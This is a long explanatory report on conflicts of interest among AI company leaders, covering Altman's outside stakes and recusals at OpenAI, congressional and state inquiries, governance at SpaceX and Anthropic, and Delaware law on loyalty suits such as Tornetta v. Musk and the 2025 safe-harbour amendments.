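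Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, complained in 2024 that he had presented himself as a director with no financial interest without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI said that the fund was in his name only temporarily and that he had no financial interest in it. It transferred control of the fund to someone else in 2024. Even if OpenAI is right, the directors needed to know who controlled the fund.

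Altman's statement that he had "no equity" in OpenAI, even if accurate, left out his stakes in its suppliers and partners. A listener could easily conclude, wrongly, that he had no financial interest in OpenAI's decisions. He was answering a question about his earnings, so it would be unfair to expect a full list of his investments in that answer, but the board did need one.

### The inquiries by Congress and the states

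On May 8, 2026, during the Musk trial, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman. He said the committee was investigating whether people were using nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies in which the nonprofits' leaders had stakes. He asked for all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, all documents about the audit committee that reviews its leaders' interests, and a briefing from a legal or other senior officer. The deadline was May 22.

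The letter is a request only for the briefing and documents, though The Decoder reported it as a demand that Altman testify. It is weak evidence against him because its facts come from news reports, including coverage of the trial. The requested documents would be more useful, because they could show whether OpenAI's rules required Altman to disclose his holdings before 2023 and how much the rules changed afterwards.

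Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists the other nine states. In their letter, they accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" and wanted his conflicts and transactions on the public record before investors bought shares. According to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), they also argued that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers", because many invest through funds that would have to hold OpenAI once it listed.

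The attorneys general also saw a risk in Altman's lack of shares. They wrote that his interests had "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance", as quoted in Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. The concern is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that he made a bad deal for OpenAI.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Law's request for comment. In court, Altman and the board's chair defended his conduct. Neither inquiry appears to have produced a public finding by early December 2026. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who agreed with OpenAI on the terms of its 2025 restructuring, did not sign the letter.

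About a week earlier, SOC Investment Group had similarly asked the SEC to examine SpaceX's filings because it was concerned about the accuracy of the company's accounts.

### OpenAI's unpublished prospectus

OpenAI has drafted a prospectus that would answer many of these questions. It submitted the draft to the SEC on May 22, 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, and announced the filing in June. The SEC allows a company to go through much of its review in private, so it can correct mistakes or abandon a listing without exposing its finances. OpenAI must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors.

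OpenAI was in no hurry to go public, saying in a statement that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Associated Press, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, 2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of concerns about AI safety, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). The delay may be sensible for safety, since it spares OpenAI some pressure from public shareholders, but investors and the public must wait until at least 2027 for a full account of its leaders' pay, holdings and insider deals.

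### Why disclosure does not remove a conflict

Disclosure lets a board keep a conflicted executive out of a decision, and lets investors demand a lower price or refuse to buy. It doesn't change the executive's financial incentive. For example, SpaceX has told investors about its billions of dollars in lease commitments to a director's firm, but the director still gains if the rent is too high. The SEC doesn't judge whether such a deal is fair. Anthropic's prospectus includes the standard warning that no regulator has approved the shares or "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

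Disclosure can make advice worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. They suggested about $20 on average when this incentive was not disclosed to the guessers, and about $24 when it was. Guessers who were told about the incentive allowed for it, but not enough, and guessed less accurately than those who weren't told. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or may have expected the guessers to discount their advice.

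A board has options that those volunteers lacked, such as paying for an independent valuation or choosing another supplier. Small shareholders have fewer options than a board. At Anthropic and SpaceX they can't outvote the founders, so in practice the main thing they can do about a conflict they dislike is sell their shares. A pension fund that must hold every company in an index can't sell.

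## Recusal, independent approval and other ways of managing a conflict

A board that learns of a conflict can keep the conflicted person out of the decision and ask someone else to check the deal. It can also change what the person owns to reduce or remove the conflict. Most companies prefer the first approach because it lets their leaders keep their investments.

### How a board approves a conflicted deal

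Suppose a lab needs chips, and its chief executive owns 10% of a startup that wants to supply them. A careful board would handle the purchase roughly as follows.

1. The chief executive tells the board about her stake, including its size and how much the order could add to its value.
2. She withdraws from the whole purchase, including the choice of which suppliers to approach. The staff who work on it report to someone else.
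3. Directors with no interest in the startup and no close ties to her take over. They hire their own lawyers and technical advisers, and they have the power to refuse.
4. The directors check the price. If the startup asks $430 million and the cheapest rival asks $400 million, they need to know whether the startup's chips are worth the extra $30 million to the lab.
5. Someone writes minutes at the time, recording who knew about the stake, who left the room and which alternatives the directors considered.
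6. The directors keep watching after they sign. A fair contract can turn into a favour if the lab later waives a penalty for late delivery or renews without asking for new bids.

For large deals, boards often form a special committee, a small group of independent directors who can negotiate and reject the deal. After Musk said a merger of SpaceX and Tesla would be a "good idea", SpaceX formed a committee to evaluate a combination and Tesla formed its own to explore closer ties, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Each company needs its own committee because the two companies' shareholders have opposite interests in the price.

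### Where the process breaks

Recusal works best when it starts early. An executive who withdraws only for the final vote may already have proposed the deal, suggested the price and chosen which alternatives the board will see.

Even an honest executive can skew those choices. In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock and three colleagues gave pairs of people the evidence from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One person played the injured rider and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Among pairs who read the evidence before learning their roles, 94% settled, compared with only 72% of pairs who learned their roles first. In the second group, the two sides' predictions of what a judge would award were also much further apart. An executive who evaluates a supplier she partly owns also knows which side she is on before she reads the evidence.

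Staff usually know what the chief executive wants, even after she recuses herself. A manager whose pay and promotion depend on her has a reason to favour her startup without being told to. SpaceX, for example, disclosed that before it listed, Musk was primarily responsible for the pay of its two other top executives, although the board approved their share awards.

The directors who review a deal can depend on the chief executive too. *Co-opted Boards* (Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, 2014) measured the share of a company's directors who had joined after its chief executive took office. Boards with a higher share paid the chief executive more and were slower to dismiss one who performed badly. Part of the pattern could arise because successful chief executives earn more and stay long enough for their boards to change. Still, it's a reason to ask how directors got the job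 as well as whether they have business ties to the company.

An executive with many conflicts is harder to police than an executive with one. Suppose a committee catches 90% of overpriced deals. A single overpriced deal then has a 10% chance of getting through. If an executive proposes 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Some of the clearest figures on recusal come from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members withdrew. Excluding the votes of members with conflicts would usually have made the result less favourable to the drug, but it would not have changed the outcome of any vote they analysed.

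Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15 years of FDA committee votes and found a clear bias among members with financial ties only to the drug's maker. They backed the drug about 63% of the time, compared with about 52% for members in general. Members who also had ties to competing companies showed no such bias. Experts who already liked a company's drugs may have been more likely to work for it, so the money may not have caused the whole difference.

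These results suggest that a committee can usually outvote a few conflicted members. But an FDA expert doesn't choose which drugs the committee reviews or decide the careers of the staff who assess them. A chief executive can propose a deal and has power over the people who evaluate it, so keeping her out of the vote solves less of the problem.

### OpenAI's audit committee and Altman's recusals

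OpenAI's board announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, but the company has not disclosed details of how the policy works or how the audit committee set up after Altman's return operates. Outsiders can't tell how large a stake an executive must report or whether a spouse's investments count. They also don't know whether the committee reviews a deal when an executive first suggests it or only before OpenAI signs, or how often it has rejected one.

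When Altman testified in 2026, Musk's lawyer asked him what recusal from the Helion dealings had meant in practice. Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reports. Both come near the end of a deal, so under that definition Altman could recuse himself and still propose that OpenAI invest $500 million in a company he partly owned. Staff then had to assess an idea that they knew came from their chief executive.

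OpenAI's refusal to invest gives little reassurance about the electricity agreements it signed in 2024 and March 2026. Judging those agreements would require knowing who negotiated them, what OpenAI gave in return and what other suppliers offered.

Altman's recusal from matters involving Helion also couldn't keep him out of all energy decisions, because securing energy and computing power took up so much of his time. A recused chief executive can still decide how much electricity OpenAI will need in the 2030s, and whether to sign long contracts with gas plants now or wait for newer technology, which would benefit every fusion company, including Helion. The board could assign long-term power buying to an executive who answers to the independent directors on that subject.

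While Altman chaired Helion, he had duties both to help it sell electricity on good terms and to help OpenAI buy it on good terms. Leaving Helion's board in March 2026 ended that conflict of duties, but not his financial interest in Helion.

In the Reddit deal, the board asked Altman to take part despite his stake, because he had the most context. Directors with no personal interest in a deal can reasonably make that choice if they know how much the person stands to gain. But a chief executive has the most context on almost any large deal, so a board that always accepted this reason would rarely exclude its chief executive. A board that needs a conflicted person to negotiate can set a maximum price beforehand and have someone else compare the terms with similar deals. Altman's answer in court doesn't show whether the board took precautions like these.

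### The agreements with Delaware and California

OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who reviewed its 2025 restructuring. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" after reviewing it for more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's agreement with Rob Bonta of California is in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two documents.

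The concession that the coalition considers most important requires the company's directors to base safety and security decisions only on OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to weigh shareholders' profits as well, so the rule removes a legal reason to release a risky model early.

The rule doesn't remove the personal financial motive, because everyone keeps their shares. An executive with billions of dollars in OpenAI stock can sincerely believe that a quick release serves humanity, and a court would struggle to separate that belief from the financial motive. Not For Private Gain points out that the rule also doesn't explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

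Neither of these limits concerns an executive who owns part of a supplier. Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists Delaware's main terms as the safety rule, the nonprofit's control of the company's board, the nonprofit's continued access to OpenAI's research, and advance notice of major governance changes. None of these would have stopped Altman from proposing the Helion investment. The general duty of loyalty and OpenAI's own policy still govern that kind of conflict.

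The nonprofit also has a safety and security committee that can halt a model's release. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, so at least one person with major influence over safety has no duty to the company's shareholders. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes a critic who thought the committee needed more independence, and reports that Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the arrangement.

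A coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits had wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity. That would have dealt with the overlap between the two boards, which the agreements largely left in place.

### The policies at SpaceX and Anthropic

Under the new approval process described in SpaceX's prospectus, the audit committee must approve or reject most of the insider deals that the SEC's Item 404 covers, including those with insiders' spouses, siblings and in-laws. A committee member with an interest in a deal can't discuss or vote on it, and the committee can hire its own advisers.

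SpaceX expects the committee to consider "the relevant facts and circumstances", but its summary of the policy mentions no requirement for competing bids or an independent valuation. The committee was also due to start with only two members, so if one had a conflict, the other would have had to decide alone.

According to Sriram's *IPO-bound SpaceX’s board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*, Steve Jurvetson, one of those two, is a former Tesla director with longstanding ties to Musk's network. He still meets Nasdaq's definition of independence. The policy treats executives' pay as pre-approved, and the pay committee, which SpaceX expected Antonio Gracias to join, handles it instead.

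Musk's votes are a bigger weakness than any of these gaps. He held 85.1% of the combined vote before the listing, and he can vote out any other director without giving a reason. The people who review his deals therefore keep their seats only as long as he lets them. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that he would be free to arrange deals that benefit him at the expense of public investors.

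The audit committee still offers some protection, since directors who approved a plainly unfair deal would risk their reputations. But the policy covers only transactions in which SpaceX or a subsidiary takes part. SpaceX's charter allows Musk to take a business opportunity to another of his companies, and if he did, the committee would have no transaction to review.

Anthropic is also on the Nasdaq, whose rules require the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review insider deals. The most important difference from SpaceX is who chooses the reviewers. Anthropic's trust elects four of its seven directors, and the founders can't remove those four by themselves. If trust-elected directors ran the review, they would have much less fear of losing their seats for refusing a founder's deal than SpaceX's directors would for refusing Musk's.

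Family ties may be harder for Anthropic to manage. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that the company hired Holden Karnofsky in January 2025 to help with safety strategy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and is the brother-in-law of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under a definition of family like SpaceX's, his job would count as an insider deal for both of them.

Karnofsky had worked on AI risk for years, so Anthropic had good reasons to want him. Independent directors can set his pay without much trouble. It is harder to protect an employee who disagrees with him about whether a model is safe, because that employee is arguing with a close relative of the company's two top executives. His household also owns about $20 billion of Anthropic stock, and no process for approving contracts addresses that incentive.

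### Changing the stake itself

Approval processes do not change an executive's investments, so some labs have also tried to limit what their leaders or overseers can own or gain, though each approach leaves some incentives in place.

| Measure | Incentive it removes | Incentive it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No equity in the lab | To raise the lab's share price | To favour outside investments, or to earn a bonus or a later share grant |
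| Capped returns | To seek growth beyond the cap | To seek growth up to the cap |
| Sale of an outside stake | To favour that company after the sale | To win it a contract before the sale, or to help friends who still own shares |
| Blind trust | To favour a company, once the trustee has sold the shares | To favour whatever the owner knows is still there |
| Disinterested trustees | To profit from a higher share price | To keep a paid post and stay on good terms with colleagues |
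| Pledge to give shares away | To get richer from the pledged shares, if the donor keeps the promise | To make the gift larger, or to keep the shares after all |

OpenAI's 2019 conflict rule limited directors' stakes in its own for-profit arm. Under the rule, a director without such a stake could vote on payouts even if he or she owned a third of a supplier. A zero-equity rule works much better when it also covers the lab's main suppliers, customers and partners.

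A cap on what a stake can pay can make its holder more careful as the stake's value nears the cap. Suppose a leader's stake is worth $900 million and can never pay more than $1 billion. A risky release has an equal chance of raising the stake's uncapped value by half, to $1.35 billion, or cutting it by half, to $450 million. Without the cap, the average result is $900 million, so the leader breaks even. With the cap, the good result pays only $1 billion and the average drops to $725 million, so the leader has a financial reason to refuse. The same cap makes no difference to this gamble for someone whose stake is worth $9 million.

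Caps also have to last. OpenAI removed its caps in 2025. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* calls this "an enormous loss", though it considers the final governance terms better than OpenAI's earlier proposal.

Selling is the simplest way to end a conflict over an outside stake, but it can be expensive. Altman's Helion stake was worth about $4.6 billion at the June 2026 valuation, on the assumptions used earlier, and his main investment was $375 million. Had he sold it all at that price, he would have owed roughly $1 billion in federal tax at the top rate of 23.8%. US government officials who have to sell assets can often postpone this tax by reinvesting the money in approved funds, but company executives can't. He would also have needed to find buyers for nearly a third of Helion, which is a private company.

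Selling the shares that create a conflict doesn't undo earlier gains. Altman had sold his Reddit shares by the end of 2025, so he no longer had a financial interest in how OpenAI treated Reddit. But if the data deal had already raised the price of those shares, he kept that benefit.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages someone's investments without telling them what the trust owns. This works well for shares in large listed companies, because the trustee can quickly replace them. It would do little for a stake like Altman's in Helion, because he would know it was in the trust and would probably hear if anyone bought it.

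Anthropic has tried to give power to people with no stake in the company, the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whom it describes as "financially disinterested". They get no shares but earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by the reporter Cory Weinberg. Fixed pay doesn't rise with the share price, so it gives trustees no reason to rush a product. But trustees serve one-year terms and are chosen by a majority vote of the trustees, so a trustee who wants to keep the income has a reason not to annoy the others.

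Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy. Together, the pledges are worth about $110 billion at the offer price. In its filing, the company describes them as voluntary and revocable, and doesn't specify the timing or recipients, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The lower figure in that title is based on an earlier share price. The founders could give directly to charities or use private foundations, which they might control themselves.

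The effect on a founder's incentives depends on how much he or she cares about the gift. Let *v* be the value the founder places on a dollar for charity, compared with a dollar to keep. For each dollar the stake gains, a founder who intends to keep the pledge values the gain at:

value of a $1 gain = 0.2 + 0.8*v*

A founder who doesn't care about the gift has *v* = 0 and only a fifth of an ordinary owner's incentive to raise the share price. At *v* = 1, the founder cares about the gift as much as the money they keep, and has the same incentive as someone who pledged nothing. For a holder of 240 million shares, a $10 rise in the price adds $480 million to the part they keep and $1.92 billion to the part they plan to give away. A founder who expects to save many lives with the gift may find it easier to justify a risky release. But people who give away most of their wealth probably care more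 than most about harm to outsiders, which gives them a reason to be careful.

Founders could reduce the incentive more reliably by giving the shares early to an independent charity that sells them. They could not take the shares back, and once the charity had sold them, a higher share price would not increase the gift.

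## Suing a disloyal officer or director under company law

If a leader profits at a company's expense, the company can sue to get the money back. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI Group, allows claims for breach of the duty of loyalty against directors, officers and controlling stockholders. Texas law, which governs SpaceX, makes such suits much harder to bring.

### Who sues and who gets the money

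Suppose a lab's chief executive hid her 10% stake in a chip startup, and the lab paid the startup $430 million for chips that a rival would have supplied for $400 million. The lab has lost $30 million, and its board can sue her for it.

Boards seldom sue a chief executive who is still in charge, so the law lets a shareholder bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. Any damages normally go to the company and come from its officers, directors, controlling stockholders or insurers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Last Dance in Delaware Court Consolidated by Chief Judge*. If the lab recovered the full $30 million, a shareholder who owned 1% of it would be only $300,000 better off. Few shareholders would pay for years of litigation for that return, so lawyers usually take the case at their own financial risk and ask the court for a fee if they win.

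Shareholders can sue directly, and keep the damages, when the harm falls on them and not on the company. This right rarely helps in a self-dealing case. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2021 that claims of overpayment or diluted voting power are derivative, as it recounts in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025).

The plaintiff must also have owned shares at the time of the deal. Someone who first bought Anthropic stock when it listed in November 2026 can't bring a derivative suit over a contract the company signed in October. The usual time limit is three years, though a court may allow longer if the insider hid the deal.

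Before suing, a shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect some company records, including board minutes and the questionnaires in which directors and officers list their interests. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, so shareholders usually can't get emails at this stage. This makes it harder to prepare a case that depends on who first suggested a deal.

### The demand on the board

Directors normally decide whether their company sues. A shareholder must therefore ask the board to bring the case (a "demand") or give specific reasons why asking would be futile. Most plaintiffs try to avoid making a demand, because the board can refuse and courts generally respect its refusal.

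Delaware courts judge futility one director at a time. They rule out any director who gained a material personal benefit from the alleged wrongdoing, who faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or who isn't independent of someone in either position. If they rule out at least half the board, the shareholder can sue without making a demand.

With all seven seats filled on Anthropic's board, a shareholder who wanted to sue a founder on the company's behalf would have to show that four directors could not judge the claim fairly. Stockholders elect only three, so the shareholder would also need evidence against at least one director elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust makes the board less likely to obey founders blindly, but it also makes founders harder to sue, because a court will assume that the trust's directors can judge a claim against a founder fairly.

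### What each side has to prove

A plaintiff whose suit gets past the board must still overcome the business judgment rule, which protects decisions by careful directors with no conflict. If a conflict removes that protection, the court may use the entire fairness test, which requires the defendants to prove both fair dealing and a fair price. Fair dealing covers who started the deal, how the two sides negotiated and what the directors and shareholders knew.

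In the chip example, the chief executive could defend the price by showing that the startup's chips were worth $30 million more than the rival's. She would still have to explain why she hid her stake. The side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, so the burden matters most when nobody knows the right price, as with power from an unproven fusion plant.

Under Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith, or deals that brought them an improper personal benefit. People might refuse to serve as directors if one honest mistake could bankrupt them, but that is no reason to protect directors who improperly enrich themselves.

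Officers get less protection than directors. A charter can't shield them from damages in a derivative suit, even if they were only careless. If a grossly negligent chief executive signed a ruinous contract, she could owe the company money while the directors who approved it owed nothing.

### Musk's 2018 pay award

The best-known recent test of these rules is *Tornetta v. Musk*. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he sued in June 2018 over a pay award that Tesla had granted Musk that year. The award gave Musk stock options in 12 equal parts, each covering 1% of Tesla's shares. To earn them all, Musk had to raise Tesla's market value to $650 billion and meet a series of revenue or profit targets. Shareholders other than Musk and his brother had approved the award with 73% of the votes cast.

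Tesla met the targets, and by January 2023 Musk had earned all roughly 304 million options. But in 2024 the Court of Chancery ruled that the award was unfair and rescinded it. Musk held only 21.9% of the votes, yet the court found that he had controlled this deal. He had set the pace of the talks, and the court saw no evidence that the board had bargained with him over the award's size.

The board also hadn't compared the award with pay at similar companies. The defendants said no similar companies existed, but the court thought a comparison was more important for such an unusual award. The shareholder vote didn't make the award valid, because Tesla had not told shareholders about some directors' conflicts or about flaws in the process.

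Tesla then gave shareholders a copy of the court's opinion and held a second vote on the award. Holders of a majority of the disinterested shares approved it again. The Court of Chancery refused to change its ruling, and the case went to the Delaware Supreme Court.

On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of CEO Compensation Package* (2025) puts the package at $55.8 billion. Rescission requires a court to return both sides to where they started, and no court could give Musk back almost six years of work. The Supreme Court held that rescission would leave him unpaid for that work, although the lower court had reasoned that his existing Tesla shares had already rewarded him with tens of billions of dollars.

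The lower court had also faulted the defendants for not proposing a smaller remedy. According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s Tesla Compensation*, the lower court took that requirement from disgorgement cases, which concern only the defendant's gain. In a rescission case, the plaintiff had to prove an alternative remedy. Tornetta had originally asked the court, as an alternative, to cut the award to match other chief executives' pay, but he dropped that request after the trial and received $1 in damages.

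His lawyers received more than that, but far less than they had hoped. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) reports that the trial court had awarded them $345 million. The Delaware Supreme Court replaced this with their expenses and four times their ordinary fees for the hours they had worked, according to Bell, Kristy and Grasso in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*.

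The justices had "varying views on liability" and chose to rule only on the remedy, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, so the result doesn't establish that the award was fair. They left open whether Musk had controlled the deal and whether the second vote had cured its defects. The practical lesson for future plaintiffs is to prove how much of an award was excessive. If Tornetta had shown that half the options would have been fair pay, he might have persuaded the court to cancel the other 152 million.

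### The settlement with Tesla's directors

A less famous suit, which a Detroit pension fund brought against Tesla's directors in 2020, recovered much more money. The fund claimed that the directors had overpaid themselves. Directors who set their own pay are on both sides of the deal, so they may have to prove entire fairness unless shareholders approved the specific amounts.

The directors denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023. They agreed to return about $735 million ($277 million in cash and $459 million in options) and to give up about $184 million more in option awards for 2021 to 2023. The $919 million total is the figure most favourable to the plaintiffs, because it counts options as if they were cash.

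The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the plaintiffs' legal fee award because the lower court had counted the "intrinsic value" of the returned options as a benefit to Tesla, according to Mealey's *Delaware High Court Reverses Fee Award In Tesla Excess Compensation Action* (2026). Intrinsic value is what the holder would gain by exercising the option immediately. When a director returns options, the other shareholders avoid some dilution, but the company receives no cash. The $277 million in cash is therefore the safest measure of what Tesla recovered.

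### Delaware's 2025 safe harbours

Musk responded to the 2024 pay ruling by seeking to move Tesla from Delaware to Texas, and SpaceX moved that year too. Delaware earns a lot of money from company registrations. In March 2025 it passed Senate Bill 21, which many saw as an attempt to keep companies that were thinking of leaving, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

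The bill rewrote section 144 of Delaware's company law. Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025) explains that the old section didn't set the standard of loyalty for conflicted deals, so judges had developed it case by case. Under those cases, a company generally needed approval from both an independent committee and the other stockholders to avoid the entire fairness test in a deal with its controlling stockholder. Either approval by itself only moved the burden of proof to the plaintiff. The new section contains "safe harbours", procedures that protect a deal from most loyalty claims.

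| Type of deal | What protects it under section 144 |
|---|---|
| With a director or officer, or a business in which they have an interest | Informed approval by disinterested directors or by disinterested stockholders |
| With a controlling stockholder | Approval by a committee of at least two disinterested directors who can negotiate and refuse, or by disinterested stockholders |
| A controlling stockholder's buyout of the other owners | Both the committee and the stockholder vote |

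In each case, the defendants can instead prove that the deal was fair. If the directors who approve a deal act in good faith and without gross negligence, a court can't award damages or undo the deal on the ground that the insider was disloyal.

The statute also makes it harder to prove that someone is a controlling stockholder. Under the Delaware Code, a controlling stockholder must have a majority of the votes, the power to choose most of the board, or at least a third of the votes plus enough managerial authority to have equivalent power. Musk's 21.9% of Tesla would not have met this test. A court applying the new law to his 2018 award would have treated it as a deal with an officer. Even so, the first shareholder vote couldn't have protected the award if shareholders lacked important facts.

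At a listed company, courts must presume that a director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence rules. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome this presumption. An interested person's role in putting a director on the board is not enough by itself.

Altman's narrow version of recusal looks less risky under this statute. An officer can propose and negotiate a deal and still be protected if the disinterested directors know about that involvement when they approve it. Altman's participation in the Helion electricity agreements would not by itself make him liable if OpenAI's independent directors knew how he had taken part, but their approval wouldn't protect him if he had hidden an important part of his role. A plaintiff would have little to recover over his proposal that OpenAI invest $500 million in Helion,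 because OpenAI turned it down.

### The constitutional challenge

The new section covers deals companies had already made, unless someone had started a case over them by February 17, 2025. A stockholder of the power company Clearway Energy challenged this in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. Clearway had bought assets from its majority stockholder in April 2024. A committee of independent directors had approved the purchase, but the stockholders never voted on it, according to a court filing by the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025).

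The stockholder sued in May 2025, about six weeks after the bill became law. The court could have examined the price despite the committee's approval under the old cases, but the new section meant that approval could end the claim. The stockholder argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally removed the Court of Chancery's power to give relief and taken away an existing claim.

On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments. In *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*, Perla, Smith and colleagues (2026) read the decision as confirming that the legislature can set the standards for reviewing these deals. The court did not decide whether Clearway paid a fair price.

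Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to use the safe harbours for deals with their controllers. This is sensible and may also help other shareholders, since a committee that can refuse a deal is better than none. But a committee can overpay heavily without being grossly negligent. Judges might have caught such a mistake under the old rules, but now they often won't review the price.

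### A deal with Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's co-founders hold their Class F share through the Founder LLC. Suppose Anthropic paid the LLC $1 billion to give up the share, so that public investors would gain a real vote. The founders would receive money that other stockholders didn't, and an investor might sue.

The court would first need to decide whether the LLC is a controlling stockholder. The LLC has 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally, which appears to meet the statute's majority test. The founders could argue that this vote fills only three of seven board seats. The investor could point out that the LLC has far more than a third of the general vote and that its members include Anthropic's chief executive and president. The trust fits the definition more easily because it elects most of the board, so Anthropic may have two controlling stockholders.

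If the LLC counts as one, Anthropic could protect the payment by giving two disinterested directors elected by the trust the power to negotiate and refuse it. If they knew all the material facts and approved the $1 billion in good faith and without gross negligence, the investor couldn't recover damages for disloyalty, even if a judge thought $400 million would have been fair.

Anthropic could instead make the deal depend on a vote of disinterested stockholders. The founders' 50.1% wouldn't count in that vote, so outside investors could block the payment. But the statute lets the company rely on the committee's approval and skip the vote.

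A contract with one founder's private business would probably get less scrutiny. One of seven members can't direct the Class F share alone, so if the founder was a director or officer, the court would likely treat the contract as an ordinary deal with an insider. The whole board could then consider it, as long as most of the disinterested directors approved. But if several founders had agreed to support each other's private deals, an investor could argue that they were a "control group", which legally counts as a controlling stockholder.

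### Suits over the public benefit

A shareholder doesn't need a large stake to sue an Anthropic founder for self-dealing, because the ownership minimum in section 367 of the Delaware Code applies only to suits over the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors.

Anthropic is listed, so its shareholders need at least $2 million in stock to sue, which was about 24,100 shares at the offer price. OpenAI Group isn't listed, so its investors need 2% of the company, which would cost about $25 billion at its November 2026 valuation. Very few of them could sue without help from a large investor such as Microsoft.

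Section 365 doesn't treat a director's stock alone as a conflict. A plaintiff who believes money influenced a vote to release a model early therefore needs evidence of another interest, such as a private stake in a customer that wanted the model early. That evidence could also support an ordinary loyalty claim.

Section 365 therefore leaves a gap where the financial stakes are largest. A director's $20 billion holding in the lab itself usually can't expose them to a loyalty suit, even though a $50 million holding in a customer can.

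### Taking an opportunity from the company

Instead of overcharging their companies, disloyal leaders sometimes take a promising business for themselves, which Delaware law calls usurping a corporate opportunity. The leading case is *Guth v. Loft*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1939.

Charles Guth was president of Loft, which made sweets and drinks and sold them in its own shops. He was unhappy with the price Coca-Cola charged Loft. When the company that owned Pepsi-Cola went bankrupt in 1931, he and a partner acquired the drink's formula and trademark through a new company. Guth used Loft's money, factory and staff to build up Pepsi, and Loft became its main customer. Loft sued, and the court gave it the Pepsi shares held by Guth and his family's company, about 91% of the total.

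Courts applying the case ask whether the company could afford the opportunity, whether the opportunity was in the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest or reasonable expectation in it, and whether taking it put the leader in conflict with the company. In 1996 the Delaware Supreme Court added that no single factor is decisive. A leader can reduce the risk of liability by first offering the opportunity to a fully informed board. Companies can also give up their claim to certain opportunities in advance, as SpaceX's charter does for Musk.

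### The Tesla shareholders' claim over xAI

Tesla shareholders made a similar claim against Musk after he founded xAI. On June 13, 2024, the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individual investors brought a derivative suit against him and Tesla's board. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024), their complaint called it "preposterous" that a chief executive could start a competing company and divert staff and resources to it.

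The plaintiffs have a strong argument that xAI falls within Tesla's line of business. Quartz reports that their complaint cites statements by Tesla and Musk that Tesla is above all an AI company. In January 2024, Musk wrote that he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. That suggests he thought Tesla could have built them, although he wrote it ten months after founding xAI.

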